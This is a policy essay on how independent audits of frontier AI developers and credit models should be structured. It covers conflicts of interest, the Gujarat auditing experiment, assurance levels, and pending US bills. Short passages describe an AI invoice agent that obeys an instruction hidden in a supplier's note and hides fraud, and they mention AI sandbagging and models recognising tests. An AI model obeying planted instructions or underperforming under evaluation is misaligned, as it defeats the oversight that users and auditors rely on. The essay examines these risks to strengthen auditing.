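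Experts may also rely on AI when they write the reference answers, as some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* did. If they use the model under test, or a closely related one, its mistakes could end up in the answers the auditor grades it against. An auditor should ask the experts which tools they used. If the experts still cannot tell whether the model's answer or the reference answer is right, the auditor should leave that question out of the score and list it among the audit's limitations.

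## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent if nothing in her dealings with the company she audits would push her towards one finding over another. Even a skilled auditor can have reasons to go easy on a company. Nobody can inspect her motives directly, so legislators regulate the circumstances that tend to distort an auditor's judgement. AI audits face five main threats to independence, and the laws of Illinois and California leave a gap in dealing with each one.

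| Threat | What the law does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. California bars any interest likely to impair independence | It is unclear how much other work the auditor may sell to the auditee |
| Reviewing one's own work | California bars audits of anything the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee | Lighter advice may still make the auditor reluctant to criticise |
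| Past or future employment | California requires a 12-month gap for some former employees and bans job talks during the audit | The auditor may join the company as soon as the audit ends |
| Dependence on access | Illinois gives the auditor a right to necessary materials. California requires the report to list gaps in access | The auditor may want the company's goodwill for other research |
| Selection and payment | Illinois forbids fees that depend on the results | The auditee chooses the auditor, pays it and can pick another next year |

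### California's rules on conflicts of interest

AB 1405, as published by CalMatters, starts with a general rule that a registered auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie between them would probably make the auditor less independent or objective. Reasonable compensation for the audit is not by itself a prohibited interest; without this exception, the rule might bar any auditor paid by the company it audits.

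It is unclear how the proviso applies to an auditor that depends heavily on one client. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year, of which $4 million comes from auditing one frontier developer. The fee may be reasonable for the work, but the firm would probably close if it lost the client. AB 1405 sets no limit on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one company. An official could argue that this degree of dependence goes beyond reasonable compensation "by itself", but the auditor could plausibly answer that the fee is reasonable for the work.

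The rule against reviewing one's own work covers systems, processes, controls and assessments, so an organisation that designed a developer's hacking tests could not later audit whether those tests were good enough. This will sometimes exclude the people who know most about the subject. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because running tests and judging a whole body of evidence are different jobs. Buck, a LessWrong forum user who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, calls them "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" and doubts that one organisation needs to do both.

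An auditor may not assign to an audit anyone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. A former engineer on a lender's credit model would have to wait a year after leaving before auditing it, but a former receptionist would not. Individuals also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit.

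An earlier draft of the California bill also banned auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. An analysis for the California Assembly describes committee amendments to "further restrict the revolving door", but the legislature later dropped the ban. An auditor can therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer immediately afterwards. Dropping the ban has some merit, since a ban might discourage scarce specialists from becoming auditors. A ban limited to the lead auditor, whose signature matters most, would have deterred fewer of them.

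AB 1405 also imposes a general duty of impartial judgement. The Government Operations Agency could adopt further standards that cap an auditor's income from one client or restore the waiting period, but it could not apply them to licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules.

### Dependence on access

An evaluator that studies frontier models needs developers to give it access. A reader commenting on Buck's post compared outside assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron. In the reader's account, the firm stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning", but replied that Redwood mostly didn't face it because it depended little on official relationships with developers. An organisation that works mainly inside those companies would have much more to lose if those relationships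 ended.

A legal right of access helps with the audit itself, but an auditor still has a reason to please the developer if it hopes to be invited to study the next unreleased model, since the developer is free to withhold that invitation. Auditors could disclose such hopes in the same way as financial interests, although neither state's law expressly requires this.

Assessors also have to decide how to treat a developer that withholds information. If they give their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by saying nothing. If they assume the worst, they may lose credibility. Buck reports that this happened to AI Lab Watch, which rated developers on safety. It initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. A separate finding of "inadequate access", as in Kim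 and colleagues' procedure, would avoid both problems if it had unwelcome consequences for the company.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron collapsed in 2001 after concealing debts and losses. Its auditor, Andersen, had also sold it consulting services, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of income if it displeased the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, followed with rules on auditors' independence in 2003.

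*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises reforms that restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited, and required disclosure of those services. The reforms also put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines.

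Both reforms would suit AI audits. A law could forbid a firm to audit a developer's safety framework while selling the developer other services. This would be clearer than judging whether each contract impairs independence. Public oversight would go further than California's register, where the agency acts on complaints. *AI auditing* argues for professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. An overseer that regularly reviewed finished audits could find careless work that neither the auditor nor the auditee had any reason to report.

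Even after these reforms, the company being audited still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported a rule that would have required companies to change auditors periodically, but it was not adopted. *AI auditing* acknowledges that an auditor who wants to be hired again may feel pressure to publish narrow and positive findings.

Credit ratings provide some evidence of this pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

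Companies can also avoid auditors who might find problems. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the algorithmic auditing firm ORCAA, has said that lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if an audit uncovers a problem their company can't fix. *AI auditing* quotes O'Neil calling this the most common reason for not getting a job. A legal duty to be audited would stop companies from going without an auditor, but they could still look for one who was unlikely to find much.

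### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party directly hired the auditor. They therefore worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to create a market without this arrangement and measure the results.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit annual audits, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Still, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

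The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
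- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system, to check both groups of auditors against independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings as just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

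Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water. Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

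This is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its findings, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and checked the reports against separate measurements. The experiment does not show which part of the new system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, if a plant could still choose its auditor, the auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee.

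### A market with few clients and few auditors

The lesson applies fairly easily to lenders, because there are many of them, many firms could learn to audit a credit model, and a second auditor can recalculate an approval rate from the same records. An agency could collect a levy from lenders, assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their calculations.

Frontier developers are a harder case. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, so no firm was likely to depend on a single plant for its survival. Suppose there are five large frontier developers and four qualified audit firms. If two of the firms helped to design a developer's tests, only two can audit it, and a random draw between them leaves the developer little uncertainty about which it will get. But the developer still could not choose the more lenient firm or dismiss it after a bad report, and this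 matters more than whether the draw is unpredictable. A public authority could appoint the auditor instead of drawing one at random, if it published its reasons so that outsiders could notice favouritism.

Auditors of frontier developers also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where this learning takes a long time, as it does in financial auditing. A fixed three-year term, with no renewal and no right for the developer to end it early, would give auditors longer to use what they learn and would remove the hope of being rehired.

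Checks on the auditors need more adjustment. If an overseer repeated each of a year's five audits with a probability of 20 per cent, it would repeat none of them in about one year out of three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Repeating a random fifth of the work in every audit would be better, and is closer to what the colleges did with the plants' readings. This would still require a second team with access to sensitive material.

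A second team can easily check how many requests a model refused or whether a manager signed a form. It is harder to check whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. Paying auditors by accuracy would work for the easily checked findings, but it might distort judgments about the testers' effort, because auditors would learn to agree with whoever was going to check them.

A firm with few competitors has a valuable reputation to protect, which may help a small market discipline itself. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration can improve incentives, but they add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

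### Grading independence

An auditor appointed and paid by the state may still repeat the auditee's mistakes if she uses the same technology. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The paper uses "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on, including its model family, tools, safeguards and hosting.

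| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
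| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and checks that anyone can repeat without the auditee | Records created in a verified environment that prevents fabrication |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a dishonest auditee needs only one weak point. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor relies on the auditee's model (0) and the system's own account of events (0), the overall grade is 0.

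Independence is hard to judge when an outside firm has good records but its tools run on the auditee's model. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to match invoices with orders and report anything suspicious. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a note on an invoice, and the agent obeys it and reports nothing. The outside firm reviews the invoices with a second agent from the same model family. That agent may well obey the hidden instruction too, even if the firm is honest.

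Ghanem and Al-Bander model this with a method engineers use when backup equipment can fail for the same reason as the main equipment. They assume that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, and that 90 per cent of those misses have a cause common to both. Out of 10,000 faults, the company's agent misses 1,000. The firm's agent also misses the 900 with a common cause, and catches about 99 of the other 100. If the firm reports 90 per cent of what its agent catches, the audit reveals about 89 of the 1,000 faults the company's agent missed, or 8.9 per cent.

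If the company's own audit team does the work instead, with unrelated tools, only 5 per cent of misses have a common cause, and the team catches about 859 of the 1,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports just 60 per cent of what it catches, so it would still report about 516, or 51.6 per cent. The internal team would have to suppress almost nine in ten of its findings before the outside firm did better.

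These figures are illustrative. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the rates and left out anything the human auditors might find without their tools. An auditor who reads the supplier's note herself, for example, does not share the agent's weakness. The results from Gujarat also suggest that a 90 per cent reporting rate is optimistic for a firm that the auditee pays. Under the old system there, about 44 per cent of the colleges' readings were over the limit, but only about 16 per cent of the auditors' were, roughly a third as many. The 60 per cent rate for insiders could be just as optimistic.

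There is better evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families that together were worth only about two independent votes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If nine judges are worth two independent votes, ρ is about 0.44, and even a thousand judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.3 votes. Adding more AI reviewers is therefore a poor substitute for a different kind of check. But those judges were scoring text, and nobody has shown that the same correlation applies to audits.

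Current laws deal mainly with the independence of the auditing party. AB 1405 does not mention the auditor's tools, although an auditor who buys access to the auditee's model has a "business" relationship with the auditee that might fall under the general rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not shared technology, and that New York City's definition of an independent auditor also leaves out shared technology.

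A minimum overall grade would be a clumsy remedy. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest requiring at least 2 in every respect for high-risk systems, but in their own model an audit at that level reveals 45.8 per cent of missed faults in the worst case, which is less than insiders reveal, even though the insiders would fail the requirement. They regard the thresholds as provisional. A law could more safely require auditors to publish all three grades and to repeat the most important checks by hand, with ordinary software or with another vendor's model. If a vendor won't disclose what its tool is built on, the proposal caps the substrate grade at 1.

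### Independent insiders

Banks have long relied on insiders to examine their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should generally have no part in developing or using it and no stake in the result, and the bank should reward them for the quality of their criticism. They also need authority to take problems to senior managers.

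Under the guidance, independence was "not an end in itself" and was to be judged by "actions and outcomes". Evidence that criticism had led the bank to change a model or stop using it counted for more than a separate reporting line. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid use of the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until it had fixed them.

In April 2026 the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, including the need for expertise, sufficient independence and standing in the organisation. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than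 $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a large bank's conventional credit model but not a general-purpose model that the same bank uses to write to customers.

Insiders have advantages as auditors. They can examine a model before release, question its developers every day and see material that a company would hesitate to show anyone else. *AI auditing* gives the example of Amazon, where an internal review in 2015 halted the deployment of a discriminatory résumé-screening tool. Insiders may also judge better than colleagues who have to please customers. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team rated complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

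A company can ignore its internal auditors, reassign them or keep their findings secret. Bank supervisors could at least count on a bank's self-interest because, as the 2011 guidance said, the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk of a bad model. This is true of a model that approves too many bad loans, but less true of one that wrongly refuses women, since the applicants bear much of the harm. It is least true of a frontier model that helps someone kill strangers. A law should therefore rely less on insiders alone as more of the harm falls on people outside the company.

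Insiders can still do much of the daily work if an outside auditor checks that they have real power. The Illinois audit must already assess internal controls and the authority of the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could apply the 2011 test by asking for every case in the past year where internal reviewers objected to a release, and tracing what happened next. If the company overruled every serious objection, its reviewers had little influence. If the reviewers never objected, the auditor should pick a few releases and examine the evidence herself.

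## How sure an auditor must be and what the finding does in law

An auditor who examines only a few of a year's releases has to generalise to report on the whole year, and readers need to know how likely she is to be wrong. Accountants deal with this by agreeing on a level of assurance before the work starts.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB's standard, ISAE 3000, has two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor must make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. She states a positive opinion, such as "the developer complied with its framework in all material respects". To give limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk, though the result must still add meaningfully to readers' confidence. She words this conclusion negatively, stating that nothing she saw led her to believe that the developer had failed to comply. ISAE 3000 does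 not define either level as a percentage.

Suppose a developer promises that two managers will approve every request to copy a model's weights. Staff made 400 copies last year, and 40 of them lacked a second approval. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the managers and check five requests, which gives her a 59 per cent chance of finding no missing approvals. If she checks 30 for reasonable assurance, that chance falls to about 4 per cent.

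The Illinois Act does not specify a level of assurance. One auditor could check five requests, another could check 30, and both could report that the developer had complied. A developer choosing on price would presumably prefer the auditor who checks five.

A single level of assurance may not suit the whole audit. An auditor can often give reasonable assurance that staff ran the promised tests, but she may be able to give only limited assurance that the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, because that depends on judgement and on methods that are still immature. She could give a separate conclusion on each claim, as long as readers can tell which level applies to each one.

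### What "substantially complied" could mean

Under ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Several small errors can be material together. Financial auditors often start from a percentage of a total, such as 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, but a safety framework has no such total.

The Illinois auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" and list any material deviations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would also require annual audits, uses the same words, and neither text defines them.

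On one reading, compliance is the share of promises kept, so a developer that kept 38 of its 40 promises would have complied at a rate of 95 per cent. But this measure gives equal weight to breaking a promise to update a web page every quarter and breaking a promise to have red teams attack the safeguards before release.

Another reading is that a developer substantially complies if it fulfils the purpose of each promise, a test courts often use when they excuse a defect of form. The developer substantially complied if the red teams finished testing before the release but filed their report a week late. It did not if they started testing after the release, even if they found nothing, because the testing was meant to inform the decision to release.

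The purpose reading seems better, but it doesn't settle how many serious breaches a developer may commit and still comply "substantially". Both texts list material deviations as a separate item in the report, which suggests that a developer can have one and still pass. Accountants already have a way to express such a result.

### Qualified, adverse and withheld opinions

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion under ISAE 3000 must determine the type of problem and how pervasive it is.

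| Problem | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a material departure | Qualified opinion: the developer complied except in this respect | Adverse opinion: the developer did not comply |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the developer complied, except possibly in this respect | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

If the developer skipped one red-team exercise but otherwise kept its promises, the auditor might give a qualified opinion. If managers routinely released models before reading the test results, she should give an adverse opinion, because most of the framework's other promises would then mean little. Many small lapses could also justify an adverse opinion if they show that nobody was enforcing the rules.

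An auditor should withhold her opinion when the missing evidence could change the overall answer. For example, the developer may have deleted the records of discarded test runs, so she cannot tell whether it published only the best results. Its security terms may have stopped her from keeping any record of what she saw. Or its promises may be so vague that she has nothing to compare the evidence with. But if she already has proof of a pervasive breach, she should report it rather than withhold her opinion.

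ISAE 3000 also requires auditors to refuse work if the client's restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer, unless the law obliges them to accept. This protects the auditor's reputation, but where audits are compulsory, the developer can then hire a less careful auditor. American listed companies must disclose when their auditor resigns, and AI law could similarly require developers to disclose which auditors turned them down and why.

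A disclaimer also needs consequences, or a developer with something to hide will prefer it to an adverse opinion. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide these consequences for the largest developers, which would have a second, licensed auditor. That auditor would have to describe any material limit on her access, and a developer that wrongly withheld access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly require the ordinary annual audit to describe such limits.

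The licensed auditor would have a harder criterion to apply. She must assess whether the developer's measures are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and has a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. At 30 per cent, the expected harm is $30 billion a year and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 10 per cent chance from a 30 per cent one for an event that has never happened, so an honest auditor might often have to decline to give an opinion on this point.

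### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. Each level includes the access given at the level below and adds more. They describe their cost estimates as loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
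| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full weights of all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, inspection of chips and buildings | Several million dollars a year |

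At AAL-1, the auditors test one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. They could discover that a model writes working code for cyberattacks, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policies, but they could miss abilities that take skill to elicit, differences between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs and deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues accept that this would not count as an audit in some other fields.

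At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that customers receive the model they examined, and ask staff how decisions are really made. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but they could miss problems outside the sample, a hidden training run, or a long and careful fraud.

At **AAL-3**, the auditors may examine any system or decision, and they watch major decisions as they happen. Someone other than the company pays them. They should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs if the company's computing records are good enough. They could still miss deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or collusion among several parties.

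At **AAL-4**, auditors assume that the company is well funded and determined to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The company should be able to escape detection only by using wholly new methods of evasion or exploiting unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

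For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start with AAL-1 and that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 soon. The Illinois audit seems to need roughly AAL-2, because the auditor must assess in detail whether senior staff have real power, and at AAL-1 she would mostly have to rely on what the company told her.

The scale also combines how much the auditor examines with how sure she is, which ISAE 3000 treats separately. Even in a three-week audit, she can be nearly certain of a narrow claim, such as that two files have the same fingerprint. A law that adopted the scale should still require her to state her confidence in each claim.

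### Whether the higher levels are achievable

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

METR's study of research at Anthropic suggests that something close to AAL-2 is practical for a single topic. But AAL-2 also requires auditors to investigate sandbagging, and nobody has a dependable way to rule it out.

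The organisational requirements of AAL-3 look achievable, since Anthropic has already agreed to give some METR staff "employee-like access". The technical requirements are much further off. Auditors are supposed to do comprehensive research on the models' internal workings, but researchers can so far identify only some internal signs, such as signs that a model recognises a test. The company is also supposed to supply cryptographic evidence of how it trained its models. Cryptographic proofs are slow even for single answers from fairly small models, so requiring a full proof of a frontier training run is not realistic today.

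Accounting for computing power is difficult too. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its records leave 5 per cent of their time unexplained. That is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Auditors would therefore need very accurate records. A California bill, SB 27, could help produce them. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing resources, subject to independent verification.

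AAL-4 depends on all of this and on trustworthy chips. A legislature that required either of the top two levels now would probably get audits that claimed to meet the level but didn't. It could still adopt the parts that already work, such as outside payment and the right to watch decisions as they happen.

### How long a finding lasts

Suppose an auditor gathers evidence from January to March and the developer publishes her report at the end of April. Just before the next annual report comes out, that evidence will be 13 to 16 months old. If the developer releases a model every two months, customers will be using several models she never examined by then. Her test results may not hold for those models, though her findings on who can approve a release may still be accurate.

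The federal proposals would require auditors to report more often. Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June, licensed auditors would report twice a year. The FRONTIER Act would let the licensed auditor decide how often to report on the largest developers, but it would require a report at least once every six months. Under both texts, an auditor who determines that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds would have to report this within seven days. Officials could also demand an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

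Audits triggered by events put effort where it is needed, but somebody has to notice each event and decide whether it counts. A developer could describe a major change as minor. A change in the system's fingerprint is harder to dispute, but it happens too often to be a useful trigger alone. If staff adjusted the filters every week and each new audit took two weeks, one team would need two years to audit one year's changes. It would be better to rerun a fixed set of tests automatically after each change and call in human auditors only if the results changed.

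Continuous auditing finds problems soonest but costs the most, and auditors who work beside the same staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Under California's AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Developers could not choose their evaluators, but evaluators could still become friends with the staff, so rotating them regularly would help.

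Brundage and colleagues favour combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. An auditor might state, for instance, that a conclusion about safeguards covers version 4.1 with its present filters and expires on 30 June, or sooner if the version or filters change.

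### From publication to an order to stop

The mildest legal effect is publication. Customers, insurers and journalists can react to a bad report if they can read the important parts. Illinois relies on developers to justify their own redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who thought that a redaction in a licensed auditor's report was too broad could ask a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review it within 30 days.

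A finding can also be evidence for enforcement. A developer that departed from its own framework would violate the FRONTIER Act and face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The consequences are weaker if a licensed auditor finds the framework itself inadequate. The developer must say within 14 days what it has done or intends to do about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor must then give an opinion of those plans. The bill does not generally require the developer to carry them out, although regulations could make corrective action mandatory in some circumstances.

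When audits can be used as evidence, employees who fear penalties may tell the auditor less. A law can reduce this problem by treating a breach more leniently if the company reported and fixed it before the auditor arrived.

The law could make a favourable finding a condition of release, as the EU does for the few high-risk systems that a notified body must assess. Neither federal text goes this far. Such a condition prevents harm instead of punishing it, but it puts great pressure on the auditor when each week of delay costs the developer millions. It also comes too late for dangers that arise while the developer uses the model internally. AB 1 would address this by requiring developers to assess catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.

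The strongest effect of a finding is an order to stop. The FRONTIER Act would give a licensed auditor 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce after determining that a model failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

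Leaving the decision to an official seems right. An auditor may know more about the model, but she has no democratic authority and could face heavy pressure from the company. The weak point is the word "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". The danger from a model that could help somebody build a weapon next year might not qualify as imminent.

### The abandoned presumption of reasonable care

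An audit could also protect the developer. Under a 2025 version of SB 813, the law under which California will designate IVOs, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care if the system injured someone or damaged property. The person harmed would have had to rebut that presumption. The legislature dropped it before passing the bill.

People who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption's effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to overcome it. Little would have changed if any plausible evidence had been enough, but most claims might have failed if courts had treated certification as nearly conclusive.

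The first argument in favour is that certification is expensive and exposes a company to criticism, so a voluntary scheme has to offer something in return. Developers would also know in advance how much care the law requires, instead of learning it from a jury years later. Specialists may judge a model's safeguards better than jurors, and can update their requirements faster than courts can decide cases.

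But the presumption would have moved part of the risk from the developer to the injured person, who has the least access to evidence. It would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and could have given them less reason to do more than their certifier asked.

Suppose a developer expects accidents to cost it $10 million a year in damages, and a further safeguard costing $3 million would halve the accidents. The safeguard saves $5 million, so it is worth buying. If the presumption defeats four claims in five, expected damages fall to $2 million and the safeguard saves only $1 million, so the developer will buy it only if the certifier insists.

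The objections are stronger while audit methods are immature, because the presumption is only as reliable as the certificate it rests on. A narrower presumption might be defensible later, such as one that covers only the system version and risks the auditor examined and lapses if the developer withheld information. Until then, a court can admit the audit report as evidence and let both sides argue about its quality.

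### When the auditor is negligent

Someone harmed after a careless audit might want to sue the auditor as well. American courts have been wary of such suits in financial cases because one mistake could expose a firm to claims from thousands of investors. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, but that people the auditor specifically meant to influence may sue over a negligent misstatement.

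Physical injury can lead to a different result. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue a magazine publisher after she slipped in shoes that carried its seal of approval. A customer who chose an AI system because of a published audit might make a similar argument. A stranger hurt by a criminal who used the system would find that argument harder to make, because she never relied on the audit.

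The FRONTIER Act would make licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A negligent auditor would not be liable. Read literally, the Act would protect even an auditor who lied on purpose from being sued over $1 billion of property damage. An unlicensed firm that carried out the ordinary annual audit would remain under the general law. The draft Great American AI Act contains a similar immunity.

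Auditors have a practical need for some protection from liability. If an auditor earns $1 million from an audit and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $1 billion, the expected damages equal the whole fee. Few firms would take the work, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But solving this problem doesn't require complete immunity for negligence. A law could instead cap damages at a multiple of the fee and require auditors to carry insurance up to the cap.

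The main remaining check on auditors in the FRONTIER Act is the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives auditors a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect their licences while making the serious warnings harder to find.

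### The three pending bills

All three proposals were still pending in early December 2026.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | California's AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Annual audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed auditor: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
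| Outside examiner | Licensed auditor, twice a year | Competent third party every year, plus a licensed auditor for the largest | Evaluators assigned by the state, working inside the company |
| Power to stop a model | No emergency orders | Secretary of Commerce | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Effect on state law | Blocks state laws on model development for three years | Blocks state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | None |

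The Great American AI Act draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. Its audit rules and its limits on state law would both lapse three years after enactment. The first audit would be due after a year, so there might be only about four rounds before Congress had to renew the system or let it end. States could keep laws that apply once a model is deployed, but under the draft, testing a model and deciding whether to release it count as development, so it is unclear how much of the Illinois audit would survive those three years.

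According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees, with no later action. If the bill has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

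OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the mandatory audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support is evidence that a leading developer considers audits bearable, but the bill would also relieve developers of stricter or conflicting duties that states might impose.

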